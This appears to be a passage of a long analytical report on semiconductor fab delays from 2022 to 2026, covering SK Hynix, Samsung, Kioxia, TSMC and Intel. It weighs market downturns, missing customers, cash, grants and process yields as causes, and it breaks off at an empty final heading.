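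Most memory chips are either DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on, or NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Chipmakers expanded output during the pandemic, when people bought more computers and phones than usual, and then demand collapsed. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell more than 60%, from about $3.40 in early 2022 to $1.30 in September 2023, according to DRAMeXchange, which tracks memory prices. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers, lost a combined 22 trillion won (about $17 billion) in 2023, The Korea Herald reported.

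SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. Micron's capex fell from about $12 billion in its 2022 financial year to roughly $7 billion in 2023. Samsung, which had far more cash, kept its spending steady at about 53 trillion won in both 2022 and 2023. A general cut in spending could therefore explain a paused fab at SK Hynix, but it is a weaker explanation for one at Samsung.

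In September 2022, Micron announced plans to spend about half as much on wafer-processing equipment as the year before, but more on construction. Cuts like these slow the installation of tools in cleanrooms without leaving an idle building site that outsiders would notice, so a list of paused fabs understates how much capacity the slump delayed.

### SK Hynix stops and restarts M15X

SK Hynix (2022) announced M15X, an extension to its M15 fab in Cheongju, South Korea, in September 2022, when demand for memory was already falling quickly. The company had profited from investing in bad times before. It raised investment by more than 10% in 2012 while it was losing money, and it built a fab in 2015 in an uncertain market, then earned record profits for two years from 2017. It expected the market to start recovering in 2024 and rebound in 2025, so it planned to start building M15X in October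 2022, earlier than first planned, and finish in early 2025.

SK Hynix suspended construction in April 2023 amid the downturn, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to boost production of advanced DRAMs at new fab* (2024). That month, it reported a first-quarter operating loss of 3.4 trillion won. The plan had lasted about six months, which would have covered little more than excavation and foundations.

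SK Hynix's forecast of the recovery turned out to be about right. The company could have paused the fab without becoming more pessimistic about 2025, because it was losing too much money to want to pay for a fab that would earn nothing for two years. A shortage of cash is therefore a plausible contributing cause, though the market-wide downturn was also behind that shortage.

SK Hynix's board approved 5.3 trillion won for the building in April 2024, and work resumed at the end of that month after a pause of about 12 months. The company said it had closely monitored market conditions before deciding to resume. It now planned to use the fab for advanced DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM that sit next to AI processors and supply them with data. It aimed to complete the building in November 2025.

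SK Hynix opened M15X slightly early. On its October 2025 earnings call, the company said that the fab had opened "after two years of construction" and that it was bringing in the first tools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule* (2025). Three years had passed since groundbreaking, so the two-year figure is right only if it excludes the pause and counts about six months of work before it and 18 months after. By January 2026, about 21 months after the restart, the fab was mass-producing HBM, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chip sector's 'hyper bull' phase driving companies to aggressively accelerate expansion, production* (2026).

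M15X therefore took roughly 39 months from groundbreaking to volume production, including a 12-month pause in construction. The other 27 months are just below the 28 to 32 that McKinsey gives for fabs in East Asia. M15X is probably among the clearest examples of a demand-driven delay that outsiders can find, because the company announced both the original schedule and the restart, and the timeline looks normal without the pause.

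There are reasons not to read too much into the 27 months. M15X stands beside an existing fab, which probably made it easier to supply and staff. Engineers may also have kept designing during the pause. And only part of the fab was running in January 2026. *With this year’s memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead* (Park, 2026) reported that the second of its two cleanrooms would be ready at the end of the year and that the plant would reach full use, about 50,000 wafers a month, in mid-2027.

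The pause delayed the fab's completion by less time than the pause itself lasted. SK Hynix had planned to finish in early 2025 and opened the first cleanroom that October, seven to nine months late, so it recovered at least three months by building faster than it had first planned. The delay still cost the company sales. Its head of HBM sales said in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, so it could have sold any extra output from a fab finished on schedule.

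### Delays that never enter a lead time

SK Hynix was also considering a larger fab in Cheongju, M17. In September 2022, it announced that it would decide on M17 after reviewing business conditions, including the chip cycle. ETNews' *Begins expansion of fab M15X in Cheongju next month* (2022) treated the project as on hold. The decision came in August 2026, when SK Hynix committed $38.1 billion to new fabs in Cheongju and nearby Yongin (Lilly, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*, 2026). Schilling's *Yongin Y2 und Cheongju M17* (2026) identifies the Cheongju project as M17.

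M17's lead time will not include the nearly four years of waiting before groundbreaking. Leaving those years out makes sense for measuring how fast the industry can build, but not for measuring how slowly it responds to demand.

The market downturn may have delayed SK Hynix's site in Yongin, but there is little evidence of how much, so its effect is easy to overstate. *Construction of $106B SK hynix Mega Fab Site Moving Along* (Shilov, 2024) reported in March 2024 that the downturn had slowed the project and that 35% of the first shell was complete, citing South Korea's industry ministry. A month later, SK Hynix said that groundwork for the site was 26% complete, slightly ahead of target, and that it would start building the first fab in March 2025. Since construction of the fab had not begun, the ministry's figure presumably referred to site preparation. The project had lost time earlier,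 partly because of a dispute with the neighboring city of Yeoju over the site's water supply.

### Samsung's longer pause at Pyeongtaek

P5 is the fifth fab at Samsung's complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Construction began in 2023, according to SemiMedia, and by February 2024 Samsung had halted it. Fan's *Samsung reportedly halts Pyeongtaek Plant 5 construction* cites sources who said Samsung's overall investment plan had hardly changed. Samsung said it had stopped for an inspection, but sources quoted in TrendForce's *Samsung Semiconductor Halts Construction of Pyeongtaek Plant 5* (2024) thought the downturn was the likelier reason.

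Samsung resumed work on its P5 fab in Pyeongtaek in November 2025, after a pause of about 21 months. The pause could have been closer to two years, because *Samsung bets big on AI with a new Pyeongtaek chip line* (Çelebi, 2025) dates the halt to late 2023. Both that article and *Samsung revives P5 fab construction for memory supercycle* (Chen and Kuo) attribute the halt to weak demand. This is probably a better explanation than a site inspection, which would not take that long.

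Samsung stopped building P5 after memory prices had passed their low point, and kept it stopped for a year and a half after SK Hynix had resumed construction. In *Samsung to resume P5 construction as AI surges memory demand*, published in mid-2024, Tsai and Yeh expected Samsung to resume as early as that year's third quarter and finish by April 2027, but it did not resume then. An industry-wide slump can explain why both companies stopped, but not why Samsung waited so much longer to resume.

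Part of the explanation is that demand for HBM was strong, while ordinary memory recovered and then weakened again. The contract price of the same 8-gigabit chip rose to about $2.10 by mid-2024 but was back at $1.35 by November. SK Hynix was Nvidia's main supplier of HBM. The Asia Business Daily reported from the P5 site that Samsung had lost the competition for that generation of HBM to SK Hynix. Samsung therefore depended more on ordinary memory. It also had less need of a new building, because P4, the fab next door, still had unused space.

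The same report mentions a controversy over changes to P5's design. Samsung's earlier Pyeongtaek fabs have cleanrooms on two levels, while P5 will have them on three, giving it six cleanrooms to P4's four. Redesigning the building takes time, so some of the pause may have been spent on that. But redesign alone is unlikely to have stopped construction for 21 months, and the restart just as memory prices soared was probably not a coincidence.

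The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung to Invest 450 Trillion Won in Korea Over 5 Years* reports that at a special management meeting, Samsung decided to restart work and build the frame, with full operation planned for 2028, to meet demand for memory from AI data centers. Since the frame still had to go up, Samsung must have stopped work before building the shell. Three months after the approval, an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 people were working on the site each day, and the builders were making pipe and cable modules elsewhere to save time.

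Samsung has kept speeding up P5. Besides moving up the cleanroom, it was negotiating with suppliers in September 2026 to bring in the first tools during the second quarter of 2027, according to Eastmoney's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026), which relayed Korean reports. That would be 17 to 19 months after the restart. Chiang's *Samsung* reports that the company broke ground on P3 in 2020 and installed its first tools there in May 2022, so P3 took 17 to 28 months without a known pause. P5 is on course to match the fast end of that range with a taller building, though earlier groundwork gave it a head start.

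### Two reasons for delay in one building

P4's history is more complicated because Samsung planned to make both memory and other companies' chips there. Samsung began the foundations in 2022 and expected to finish in 2024, according to Daum's *Samsung Engineering and Samsung Heavy bag big P4 contracts*. When it halted P5 in February 2024, it was reportedly prioritizing a foundry line in P4, hoping to win customers from TSMC.

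Samsung postponed the foundry line at P4, its fab in Pyeongtaek, because it had trouble securing major clients, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung halts foundry line construction at P4 amid customer challenges*. In September 2024 it told key suppliers that it was postponing equipment and infrastructure orders for P4, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Suspends Construction and Contract Plans for Pyeongtaek P4* (2024), though Samsung had not confirmed this. By mid-2025 the city had issued permits for partial use of P4, but Samsung had yet to confirm whether two of the fab's four phases would make memory or foundry chips, according to Daum's *Samsung gears up for new factory construction in Pyeongtaek*. By January 2026 Samsung was trying to start P4 early.

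P4 was therefore delayed because a memory line there needed better prices and the foundry line needed named customers. Samsung could choose to use the foundry space for memory instead, an option that a foundry-only company doesn't have.

### Why stop before the shell is up?

An owner that can afford the building and has no other space to fill should prefer to pause once the shell is finished. In 2023 and early 2024, neither SK Hynix nor Samsung met both conditions, and both stopped much earlier. SK Hynix was short of cash, and even the shell, the cheap part of a fab, costs trillions of won. Samsung already had a partly empty building next door, so a second one would have added little. Because SK Hynix had stopped so early, it needed about 18 months to get from the restart to the first tools.

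Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND flash, came closer to the expected pattern. It planned to start building the second fab at its Kitakami plant in April 2022 and finish in 2023, but did not complete the building until July 2024. Kioxia (2024) then announced that, as demand was recovering, it would invest gradually "while closely monitoring flash memory market trends" and start operation in the fall of 2025. The fab started operating that September, on the revised schedule (Kioxia, 2025). Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk planned to raise capacity in stages in line with the market and expected meaningful output in the first half of 2026, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Kioxia, Sandisk New IC Fab to Meet Demand in AI*.

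Kioxia clearly slowed the project to suit the market, since it said as much about its investment, but how many months that added is uncertain. The building was at least seven months late, and Kioxia did not publish a date on which it stopped work. The fab started operating 14 months after the building was finished. Installing and qualifying tools typically takes six to 15 months, so Kioxia may have waited for eight of those months, or hardly at all.

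### TSMC changes a fab's purpose and postpones tools

The slump also affected foundries, and TSMC changed its plans for a fab in Kaohsiung. In November 2021 it announced that the fab would make 7nm and 28nm chips from 2024. In October 2022, soon after work on the site began, the company told analysts it was postponing the 7nm part because demand for smartphones and PCs had weakened. In August 2023 it confirmed that it would use Kaohsiung for 2nm chips, its most advanced, and it began making them in volume in late 2025.

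The downturn in effect cancelled TSMC's 7nm fab in Kaohsiung, and the 2nm fab that replaced it kept to the schedule of the 2nm process. Production at the site slipped by one or two years, but it would be a mistake to record this as waiting time. No 2nm process was ready for production in 2024, so the new fab could not have met the original date however many customers TSMC had.

TSMC also appears to have slowed its tool purchases. In September 2023 it told major suppliers to delay deliveries of high-end equipment, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Business Day, *TSMC urges delay in chip equipment deliveries amid demand fears* (2023). The sources said TSMC wanted to control costs because it was increasingly nervous about demand, and that suppliers expected the delay to be short. TSMC declined to comment on "market rumour" and referred Reuters to Wei's July comments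 about the weak economy.

Two other pieces of evidence support the report. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, had confirmed that customers had pushed back some orders for high-end tools, though he did not name them, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Reportedly Tells Vendors to Delay Fab Equipment Deliveries* (2023). TSMC's capital spending also fell to about $30.4 billion in 2023, below the low end of its July guidance. It had risen by 21% to $36 billion in 2022, according to BusinessLIVE's *TSMC urges ‘delay in chip equipment deliveries’ amid demand fears* (2023).

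The sources did not say which fabs the tools were for. If some were meant for Arizona, where TSMC was short of installers, later delivery would have made sense even with strong demand. The report is therefore weak evidence that the downturn contributed to the first Arizona fab's delay, and it does not change the conclusion that labor was the main cause.

### Earlier empty shells

Chipmakers were leaving fabs unfinished long before 2022. Micron started building a large memory fab in Lehi, Utah, in 1995 but halted work early in 1996, with most of the shell built, when DRAM prices collapsed. It later used part of the building to test chips. The building did not become a working fab until about a year after Micron and Intel formed a joint venture in 2006 to make NAND flash there.

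Texas Instruments broke ground on a fab in Richardson, Texas, in 2004, finished the shell around 2006 and left it empty, partly because of weak demand. In 2007 the company also decided to stop developing its own advanced processes for digital chips and rely more on foundries, which removed much of the fab's original purpose. In 2009 it decided to equip the building for analog chips, such as those that manage power, and bought cheap tools from Qimonda, a memory maker that had gone bankrupt in the slump. It planned to ship the first chips by the end of 2010.

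Intel announced Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, in 2011 and expected to finish it in 2013. In January 2014, with PC sales falling, Intel said it would leave the building idle for the time being. In February 2017, it announced plans to spend $7 billion to complete the fab within three or four years. The fab opened in 2020.

| Fab | State when work stopped | Length of pause | From restart to production |
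|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Lehi | Most of the shell built | About 10 years | About 1 year |
| Texas Instruments, Richardson | Shell finished | About 3 years | A little over 1 year (planned) |
| Intel, Fab 42 | Shell finished | About 3 years | About 3½ years |
| SK Hynix, M15X | Six months into construction | 12 months | 21 months |
| Samsung, P5 | Frame not yet built | 21–24 months | 26–37 months (planned) |

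A finished shell helped in Lehi and Richardson, where production followed about a year after the decision to go ahead. It helped Intel much less at Fab 42, which took longer after its restart than M15X did, even though M15X had hardly any building to return to. Intel had planned to take three or four years, and it also had trouble for years with the 10nm process it eventually used there. The time after a restart can therefore include technical delays and even a second period of unhurried work, so it isn't always a good measure of how fast the owner could have moved.

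The older pauses were also much longer. Micron and Texas Instruments both ended up making a different kind of chip from the one they had planned, which suggests that those fabs never regained the demand they were built for. In the recent slump, AI revived the memory market within about two years, so the pauses at M15X and P5 were short. A forecaster who took the recent pauses as typical would underestimate how long a fab can stand empty without such a recovery.

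### How many of the recent delays were deliberate?

The table below applies the seven cause labels to a selection of 11 projects whose owners changed their plans between 2022 and 2024. M17 is not included because SK Hynix had not started it and had not given it a date in its 2022 announcement.

| Project | What changed | Main cause | Other possible causes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X | Completion moved from early 2025 to late 2025 | Market-wide downturn | Shortage of cash | High |
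| SK Hynix, Yongin | Early work slower than first planned | Permits | Market-wide downturn | Low |
| Samsung, P5 | Work halted until November 2025 | Market-wide downturn | Missing customers; redesign | Moderate |
| Samsung, P4 | Foundry line postponed; completion in 2024 missed | Missing customers | Market-wide downturn | Moderate |
| Kioxia, Kitakami | Building finished in 2024, not 2023 | Market-wide downturn | Shortage of cash | Moderate |
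| TSMC, Kaohsiung | 7nm fab due in 2024 replaced by a 2nm fab | Market-wide downturn | None apparent | High |
| TSMC, Arizona | First fab moved from 2024 to 2025; second from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 | Labor (first fab); subsidies (second) | Market-wide downturn; missing customers | Moderate |
| Samsung, Taylor | Opening in late 2024 missed; tools postponed | Missing customers | Process trouble | Moderate |
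| Intel, Ohio | Opening moved from 2025 to 2026 | Missing customers | Subsidies; shortage of cash | Moderate |
| Intel, Germany and Poland | Projects paused for about two years | Missing customers | Shortage of cash | Moderate |
| Micron, Clay | Start of construction in 2024 missed | Permits | None apparent | Moderate |

A lack of demand was the main cause in eight of the 11, either across the market or for the particular fab. The evidence is stronger for some of the eight than for others. SK Hynix, Kioxia, TSMC (for Kaohsiung) and Intel (for Germany and Poland) publicly tied their decisions to market conditions. Intel's case counts as missing customers because the chip market as a whole was growing again by September 2024, so the weak demand was for Intel's output in particular. For P5 and P4, the explanation rests mostly on unnamed sources and the timing.

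This evidence strongly supports the claim that many recent delays were deliberate, but it does not show that most were, because the selection favors deliberate delays. Newspapers cover a halted megaproject much more thoroughly than a fab that opens five months late because its pipes were late, and the cases here came from a search for fabs that stopped in a downturn. Estimating the true share would require a full register of projects, such as the database that SEMI sells to subscribers, and the cause of every delay in it.

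## Fabs slowed for lack of customers: Samsung in Taylor and Intel in Ohio

SK Hynix and Samsung restarted their paused memory fabs once AI had revived the memory market. But Samsung's foundry fab in Taylor, Texas, and Intel's pair of fabs in New Albany, Ohio, kept slipping even as chip sales recovered, so the market slump can't explain those continued delays. Both companies lacked customers for these fabs, and it is harder to explain why. If customers stayed away because the chips weren't good enough, delays that look like business decisions may have had a technical cause.

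### Taylor slips from 2024 to 2027

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, at an estimated cost of $17 billion. It planned to start construction in the first half of 2022 and mass production in the second half of 2024, two to three years later. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, so some delay was likely however many customers Samsung found.

| Date of statement or report | Date given for Taylor |
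|---|---|
| November 2021 | Mass production in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Production in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Full production in the second half of 2026 (press reports) |
| May 2026 | Customers begin production in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Trial runs in December 2026, commercial production in 2027 |

Industry sources gave the latest date for trial runs, mid-to-late December, but Samsung has not confirmed it, according to ANI's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December*. A spokesperson did say in late October that the fab would be fully operational by the end of 2026. The company has separately said that output will ramp up in 2027, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, also puts commercial production in 2027.

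Samsung can therefore claim to have opened the fab in 2026, as it promised in 2024, though it will have only a trial line by then. Press reports often put the delay at about two years, which is right if it is measured to the trial runs. The planned start of mass production has slipped by between two and about three and a half years.

The building was late too. Samsung C&T, the affiliate constructing it, first expected to finish in April 2024 and later moved the deadline to the end of October 2025. The work was 91.8% complete in March 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025). The original deadline left three to eight months before mass production, but installing and qualifying the tools typically takes six to 15 months, so Samsung must have planned to move tools into parts of the building while crews finished the rest.

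### An almost finished building without tools

By October 2024, when tools should have been arriving, Samsung had postponed deliveries from ASML because it had not won any major customer for its Taylor fab, three people told Reuters. Two of them said the shipments included extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer and cost about $200 million each. Three other people said Samsung was also holding back orders from other suppliers, some of which had sent their staff home and begun looking for other customers. Reuters' *Samsung delays taking deliveries of ASML chip gear* (2024) also quotes analysts at Macquarie, an Australian bank, who warned that the fab could become "a stranded asset".

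Samsung replied that it still planned to start production in 2026 and that the departing staff were on a routine rotation. It said much the same nine months later, when Nikkei Asia asked about the missing tools. "There are no customers," a source close to the project told the newspaper, adding that Samsung couldn't do anything with equipment even if it brought some in. In the full article, which Nenni (2025) reposted in *Samsung delaying completion of US chip plant due to lack of customers*, Samsung declined to say whether it was having trouble finding buyers.

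All of this comes from unnamed sources, but other evidence is consistent with it. Samsung stopped with the building nearly complete and no tools in it, which is the cheapest point to stop. It also had spare capacity elsewhere, since its foundry lines were running at around 50% of capacity in the second half of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Opening another fab would have added costs and no sales. When ASML cut its sales forecast that October, its finance chief blamed "very specific competitive issues in the foundry business" and said some customers were delaying fabs. He didn't name Samsung, but it fits the description.

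News reports at the time gave two other explanations for the delay. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported that Samsung was delaying its tool orders while it decided whether to switch the fab from 4nm to 2nm chips, according to Evertiq's *Samsung confirms further delay to its Texas fab*. Business Korea blamed the delay on poor yields from Samsung's newest processes and said the company had withdrawn most of its staff from the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's yield issues reportedly delays Taylor fab launch to 2026*. Both explanations point toward a technical cause, and either could be true alongside a lack of customers.

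Slow subsidies explain little of Samsung's delay. Its federal award became final in December 2024, at up to $4.7 billion instead of the $6.4 billion first proposed, but the company was still in no hurry to install equipment in July 2025.

### What the Tesla contract changed

Samsung's new Texas fab had faced long delays because the company struggled to keep and attract major clients, according to Reuters' *Tesla-Samsung $16.5 billion supply deal may spur chipmaker's US contract business* (2025). On July 26, 2025, Samsung signed a contract to make chips for Tesla until the end of 2033. The contract was worth 22.8 trillion won (about $16.5 billion), or 7.6% of Samsung's revenue in the previous year. Tesla paid nothing in advance, according to Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the fab would be dedicated to Tesla's AI6 chip and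 called the stated value "just the bare minimum", Transport Topics reported.

The guaranteed amount would not fill the fab. Samsung aims for a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month at Taylor. At an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, a full fab would bring in $12 billion a year. Tesla's minimum, spread over the seven years from 2027 to 2033, is about $2.4 billion a year, a fifth of the full fab's revenue. Tesla is an anchor customer because its order was large enough for Samsung to start buying tools, and because other buyers may be more willing to trust a fab that already has one demanding customer.

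Work sped up after the contract. In October 2025 Samsung told investors it would complete construction and install equipment at Taylor, and keep its foundry investments "flexible" and in line with customer demand, according to ANI's *Samsung ramps up Taylor chip complex in the US*. By February 2026 the city had allowed Samsung to occupy about 88,000 square feet of the fab, and the company was preparing to test its EUV machines in March, as Lee reported in *Samsung secures key operation approval for $37B Taylor factory* (2026). In April 2026, nine months after the contract, Samsung held its ceremony for the arrival of the tools.

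The best evidence that customers controlled the timing is that Samsung left the fab unequipped after its subsidy was settled and equipped it after a buyer signed. Good yields don't explain the change, because in the month of the ceremony industry estimates still put Samsung's 2nm yield at 50% to 60%, against 80% to 90% for TSMC, according to The Korea Herald's *Musk confirms Samsung will produce upgraded AI4+ self-driving chip*.

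Even with the Tesla contract, Samsung could not start making chips in Taylor quickly. If trial runs begin in December 2026, they will come 17 months after the signing, even though most of the building was already standing when Tesla signed.

### Did customers stay away because the process was weak?

Samsung held off buying tools for Taylor because the fab had no customers. That is surprising, since Samsung had a new fab in Texas, a federal grant and decades of experience, and AI was booming. An obvious explanation is that Samsung's chips were worse than TSMC's. If so, a technical problem caused the lack of customers.

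Tech Times attributes Samsung's missed 2024 date to the switch from 4nm to 2nm and to 2nm yields that improved more slowly than the company had expected. The article is right that the yields were low, but it doesn't explain why work on the tools restarted after a contract rather than after a jump in yield.

| Period | Process | Estimated yield | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3nm and newer | "10% to 50%" | Tom's Hardware, citing Business Korea |
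| September 2025 | First version of 2nm | About 50% | Tech Times |
| Early 2026 | First version of 2nm | 55–60% | Tech Times |
| April 2026 | 2nm | 50–60% | The Korea Herald |
| Mid-2026 | 2nm | Above 60% | Nam |

These yield figures are outsiders' guesses. Tom's Hardware noted that Business Korea contradicted itself in one article, and the last figure is a market assumption that Nam (2026) relayed in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*. Large chips also have lower yields than small ones on the same process, so estimates based on different chips aren't strictly comparable. Still, nobody in the industry seems to have thought Samsung's yields were close to TSMC's.

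If 55% of Samsung's chips work and 85% of TSMC's do, a customer needs about 55% more wafers from Samsung to get the same number of working chips. Samsung would have to charge roughly 35% less per wafer to match TSMC's cost per working chip. It could presumably have found buyers at a low enough price, but it would have lost money on them, and its foundry business was already making losses.

TSMC's experience in Arizona strengthens the objection. Its first fab there makes 4nm chips, the kind Samsung had planned for Taylor. TSMC said in October 2024 that American customers had committed strongly to the fab, and by mid-2025 it had Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google as clients. These orders suggest that customers wanted 4nm chips made in America but preferred to buy them from TSMC. That conflicts with the account of a supply-chain executive, who told Nikkei Asia that local demand for chips was not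 particularly strong and that the processes Samsung had planned no longer suited customers.

Low yields were probably the largest of several reasons Samsung's foundry lacked customers. Joanne Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, told Nikkei Asia that the foundry had suffered from unstable yields and lost orders, but she also blamed American restrictions on making advanced chips for China. In addition, large buyers had already adapted their designs to TSMC's processes, and moving them to Samsung would have been costly.

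The delay from Samsung's switch to 2nm in Taylor had both commercial and technical causes. A source told Nikkei Asia that Samsung changed the plan to meet customer demand. Samsung was already making 4nm chips in volume in South Korea, so it could have made them in Taylor had anyone ordered them. Because the 4nm line had no buyers, Samsung was free to change the process. But it began mass production of 2nm chips in South Korea only in 2025, and it can hardly start at a second site before it has learned to make the chips at the first. Once Samsung chose 2nm, no contract could have brought the fab back to its 2024 date. TSMC's change of plan in Kaohsiung had the same effect.

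Tesla signed up despite the low yields, betting that Samsung would improve before AI6 went into production years later. Musk said that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient and that he would walk the production line himself, which few customers would want to do. Tesla also limited its risk on its earlier AI5 chip, which both Samsung and TSMC will make. Low yields made customers hard to find, but the contract shows that Samsung could still win one.

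Samsung has also continued to have process problems since the contract. Tom's Hardware reports that volume production of AI6 has slipped by about six months, toward late 2027, because an engineering run on Samsung's 2nm line was delayed. This part of the delay is technical, since the customer is waiting for the fab.

### How much of Taylor's delay was technical?

If Samsung had signed contracts for 4nm chips by early 2024, its Taylor fab would probably have reached volume production one to two years sooner. At the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab, it would have done so between mid-2025 and early 2026 instead of in 2027. About a year of the delay would have happened anyway because the original date was too early. The lack of customers is therefore still the main cause, though process trouble contributed. If Samsung had designed Taylor as a 2nm fab from the start, the main cause would be process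 trouble.

If customers stayed away mainly because of Samsung's yields, much of the one to two years of delay attributed to missing customers also had a technical cause, in addition to the year of directly technical delay. At least half of the total delay, and possibly nearly all of it, would then be due to things that Samsung or its builders could not yet do. Confidence in this range is low because it depends on why companies chose TSMC, and their reasons are unrecorded.

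The root cause matters for judging Samsung's management or technology, while the direct cause matters for estimating how fast the fab could have opened if buyers had been waiting.

The two also interact, because a weak process keeps customers away only while they have a better alternative. A source told Lee that price increases at TSMC had made Samsung more attractive to American technology companies. Samsung now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 on every process below 8nm, as Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung's own memory unit pushes its foundry toward a 2027 capacity crunch*. Samsung's yields have improved, but probably not enough to explain the turnaround. Some of those customers are likely coming because TSMC is full, so yields that were too low to attract them in 2024 could be good enough in 2027.

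Samsung has expanded its plans accordingly. It was due to begin building a second Taylor fab in November 2026 and start mass production there in 2030, according to ANI. Industry sources say Samsung already has orders for the second fab to make base dies, the bottom chips in HBM stacks, for memory going to AMD and Nvidia. No one has publicly confirmed these orders.

### Ohio slips from 2025 to 2030 or 2031

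Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and broke ground that September. The first fab was to open in 2025. Evertiq reported an early delay to 2026. Intel later delayed the start of production to 2027, and then the plant's completion to 2030, according to ENR's *Intel Delays Completion of First Ohio Plant to 2030*.

In Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), dated February 28, manufacturing head Naga Chandrasekaran told employees in Ohio that the company would complete the first fab in 2030 and begin operations there in 2030 or 2031. The second would follow in 2032. He wrote that Intel was slowing construction to align the start of production "with the needs of our business and broader market demand", and could speed up again "if customer demand warrants". He did not mention a shortage of workers, late permits or trouble with the buildings. The update is as close as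 a large chipmaker has come to announcing in writing that it is choosing to build slowly for lack of demand.

Intel announced the 2030 date before Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025, though press reports often connect the delay with him and his approach of waiting for customers before building. His predecessor, Pat Gelsinger, had left in December 2024. Tan slowed the work further in 2025, saying that the company had invested too much too soon, according to WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*. He did not change the 2030 target, which suggests that the schedule he inherited had some slack or that Intel expects to build faster later.

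Intel has built slowly in Ohio. It finished the basement level of the first fab in the last quarter of 2024 and said in February 2025 that work above ground was underway. On October 21, 2026, almost two years after finishing the basement, it announced that it had installed the first large structural truss, one of the heavy frames that hold up the building. By comparison, SK Hynix took about 18 months to go from restarting work on M15X, where little had been built, to bringing in the first tools.

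Intel kept spending in Ohio even as it deliberately slowed construction. It had put in $3.7 billion by the end of 2024 and more than $5 billion by the end of 2025, so it spent at least $1.3 billion in 2025, compared with an average of about $1.6 billion a year from groundbreaking through 2024. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said in Journal-News' *Ohio Senator says he's optimistic Intel will continue to invest* that over 1,000 people were working on the site in September 2025. The slowdown is harder to measure than those at M15X or P5 because Intel never stopped work, so there is no date when a pause began. An outsider who looked only at annual spending could miss it. The clearest sign is that the project never reached its expensive phase. On the original schedule, Intel would have spent most of the $28 billion budget by 2025.

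### Customers, cash and grants

Intel had three plausible reasons to delay: too few customers, too little money and late federal grants. News reports tend to list them together. Shipkowski (2025), in *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025*, mentions "financial concerns", Gelsinger's departure and other problems. Their timing helps to distinguish the three reasons.

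Late grants can explain only the early slips. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which funds the subsidies, in the summer of 2022, but Intel's award wasn't final until November 2024. The award was for up to $7.86 billion across four states, and the Commerce Department assigned at least $1.5 billion of it to New Albany. Waiting for this money may have delayed work in 2023 and 2024. But Intel announced the slip to 2030 three months after the award became final, when it had already received $2.2 billion. The New Albany share is also only about 5% of the project's cost. A grant of that size might tip a close decision, but it could not justify equipping two fabs without customers.

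In August 2025 the federal government took a 10% stake in Intel by converting $8.9 billion in unpaid grants into shares. This removed most of the uncertainty about whether Intel would receive the money, but the Ohio fab's schedule did not change.

A shortage of cash is a stronger explanation for the February 2025 delay. Intel had just had a year of heavy losses and mass layoffs, and postponing the tools would save it a lot of money. Tom's Hardware observed at the time that the delay significantly reduced Intel's capital spending for 2025 to 2028. With more cash, Intel might have finished the Ohio shells and left them ready, as its own shell-first policy recommended.

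Lack of cash has since become a weaker explanation for the Ohio delay. Semafor's *Intel seeks operating partners for Ohio chip fab* reports that by July 2026 Intel's shares had risen 161% in a year and the government's backing had given the company the means to compete with larger rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel has raised its planned capital spending for 2026 and begun equipping Fab 62, where it already had a finished shell. Intel did not move up the Ohio schedule. The company can evidently pay for a fab when it thinks it needs one, although money is still a constraint because its foundry division lost about $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

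Intel has not announced a major outside customer for Ohio. UA.News' *Intel installs first large load-bearing truss at Ohio factory* reports that it also lacks one for 18A, the advanced process it has used in Arizona since late 2025 to make its own processors. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on data-center products, but WVXU notes that the agreement isn't directly connected to New Albany. President Trump said in June 2026 that Apple and Intel were discussing a deal to make some chips, but Semafor found no clear sign of the outcome.

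Lack of cash and lack of customers overlap as causes of delay. Husted said the pace in Ohio would depend on Intel finding a buyer, since buyers fund much of a fab's equipment, the Journal-News reported. A contract would then give a chipmaker both a reason to buy tools and part of the money for them. Some contracts include no advance payment, however, such as Tesla's with Samsung.

As in Taylor, weak technology is probably part of the reason Intel lacks customers. Its foundry has struggled to win them because of yield problems and late processes, while Nvidia, Apple and AMD have relied on TSMC, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix in talks to buy Intel's Ohio chip campus*. Intel's 18A process works well enough for chips Intel sells under its own name, but outside customers are harder to win over because they can compare it with TSMC's.

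Grants and the weak market of 2023 probably account for much of the Ohio fab's delay from 2025 to 2027, and nothing suggests that grants mattered after that. The evidence points to a lack of customers as the main cause of the further delay to 2030 or 2031. A shortage of cash also contributed, heavily when Intel made the decision and less since. The lack of customers is a more certain cause for Ohio than for Taylor because Intel gave that reason itself, even though it was embarrassing for a company trying to attract foundry business.

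### A possible tenant

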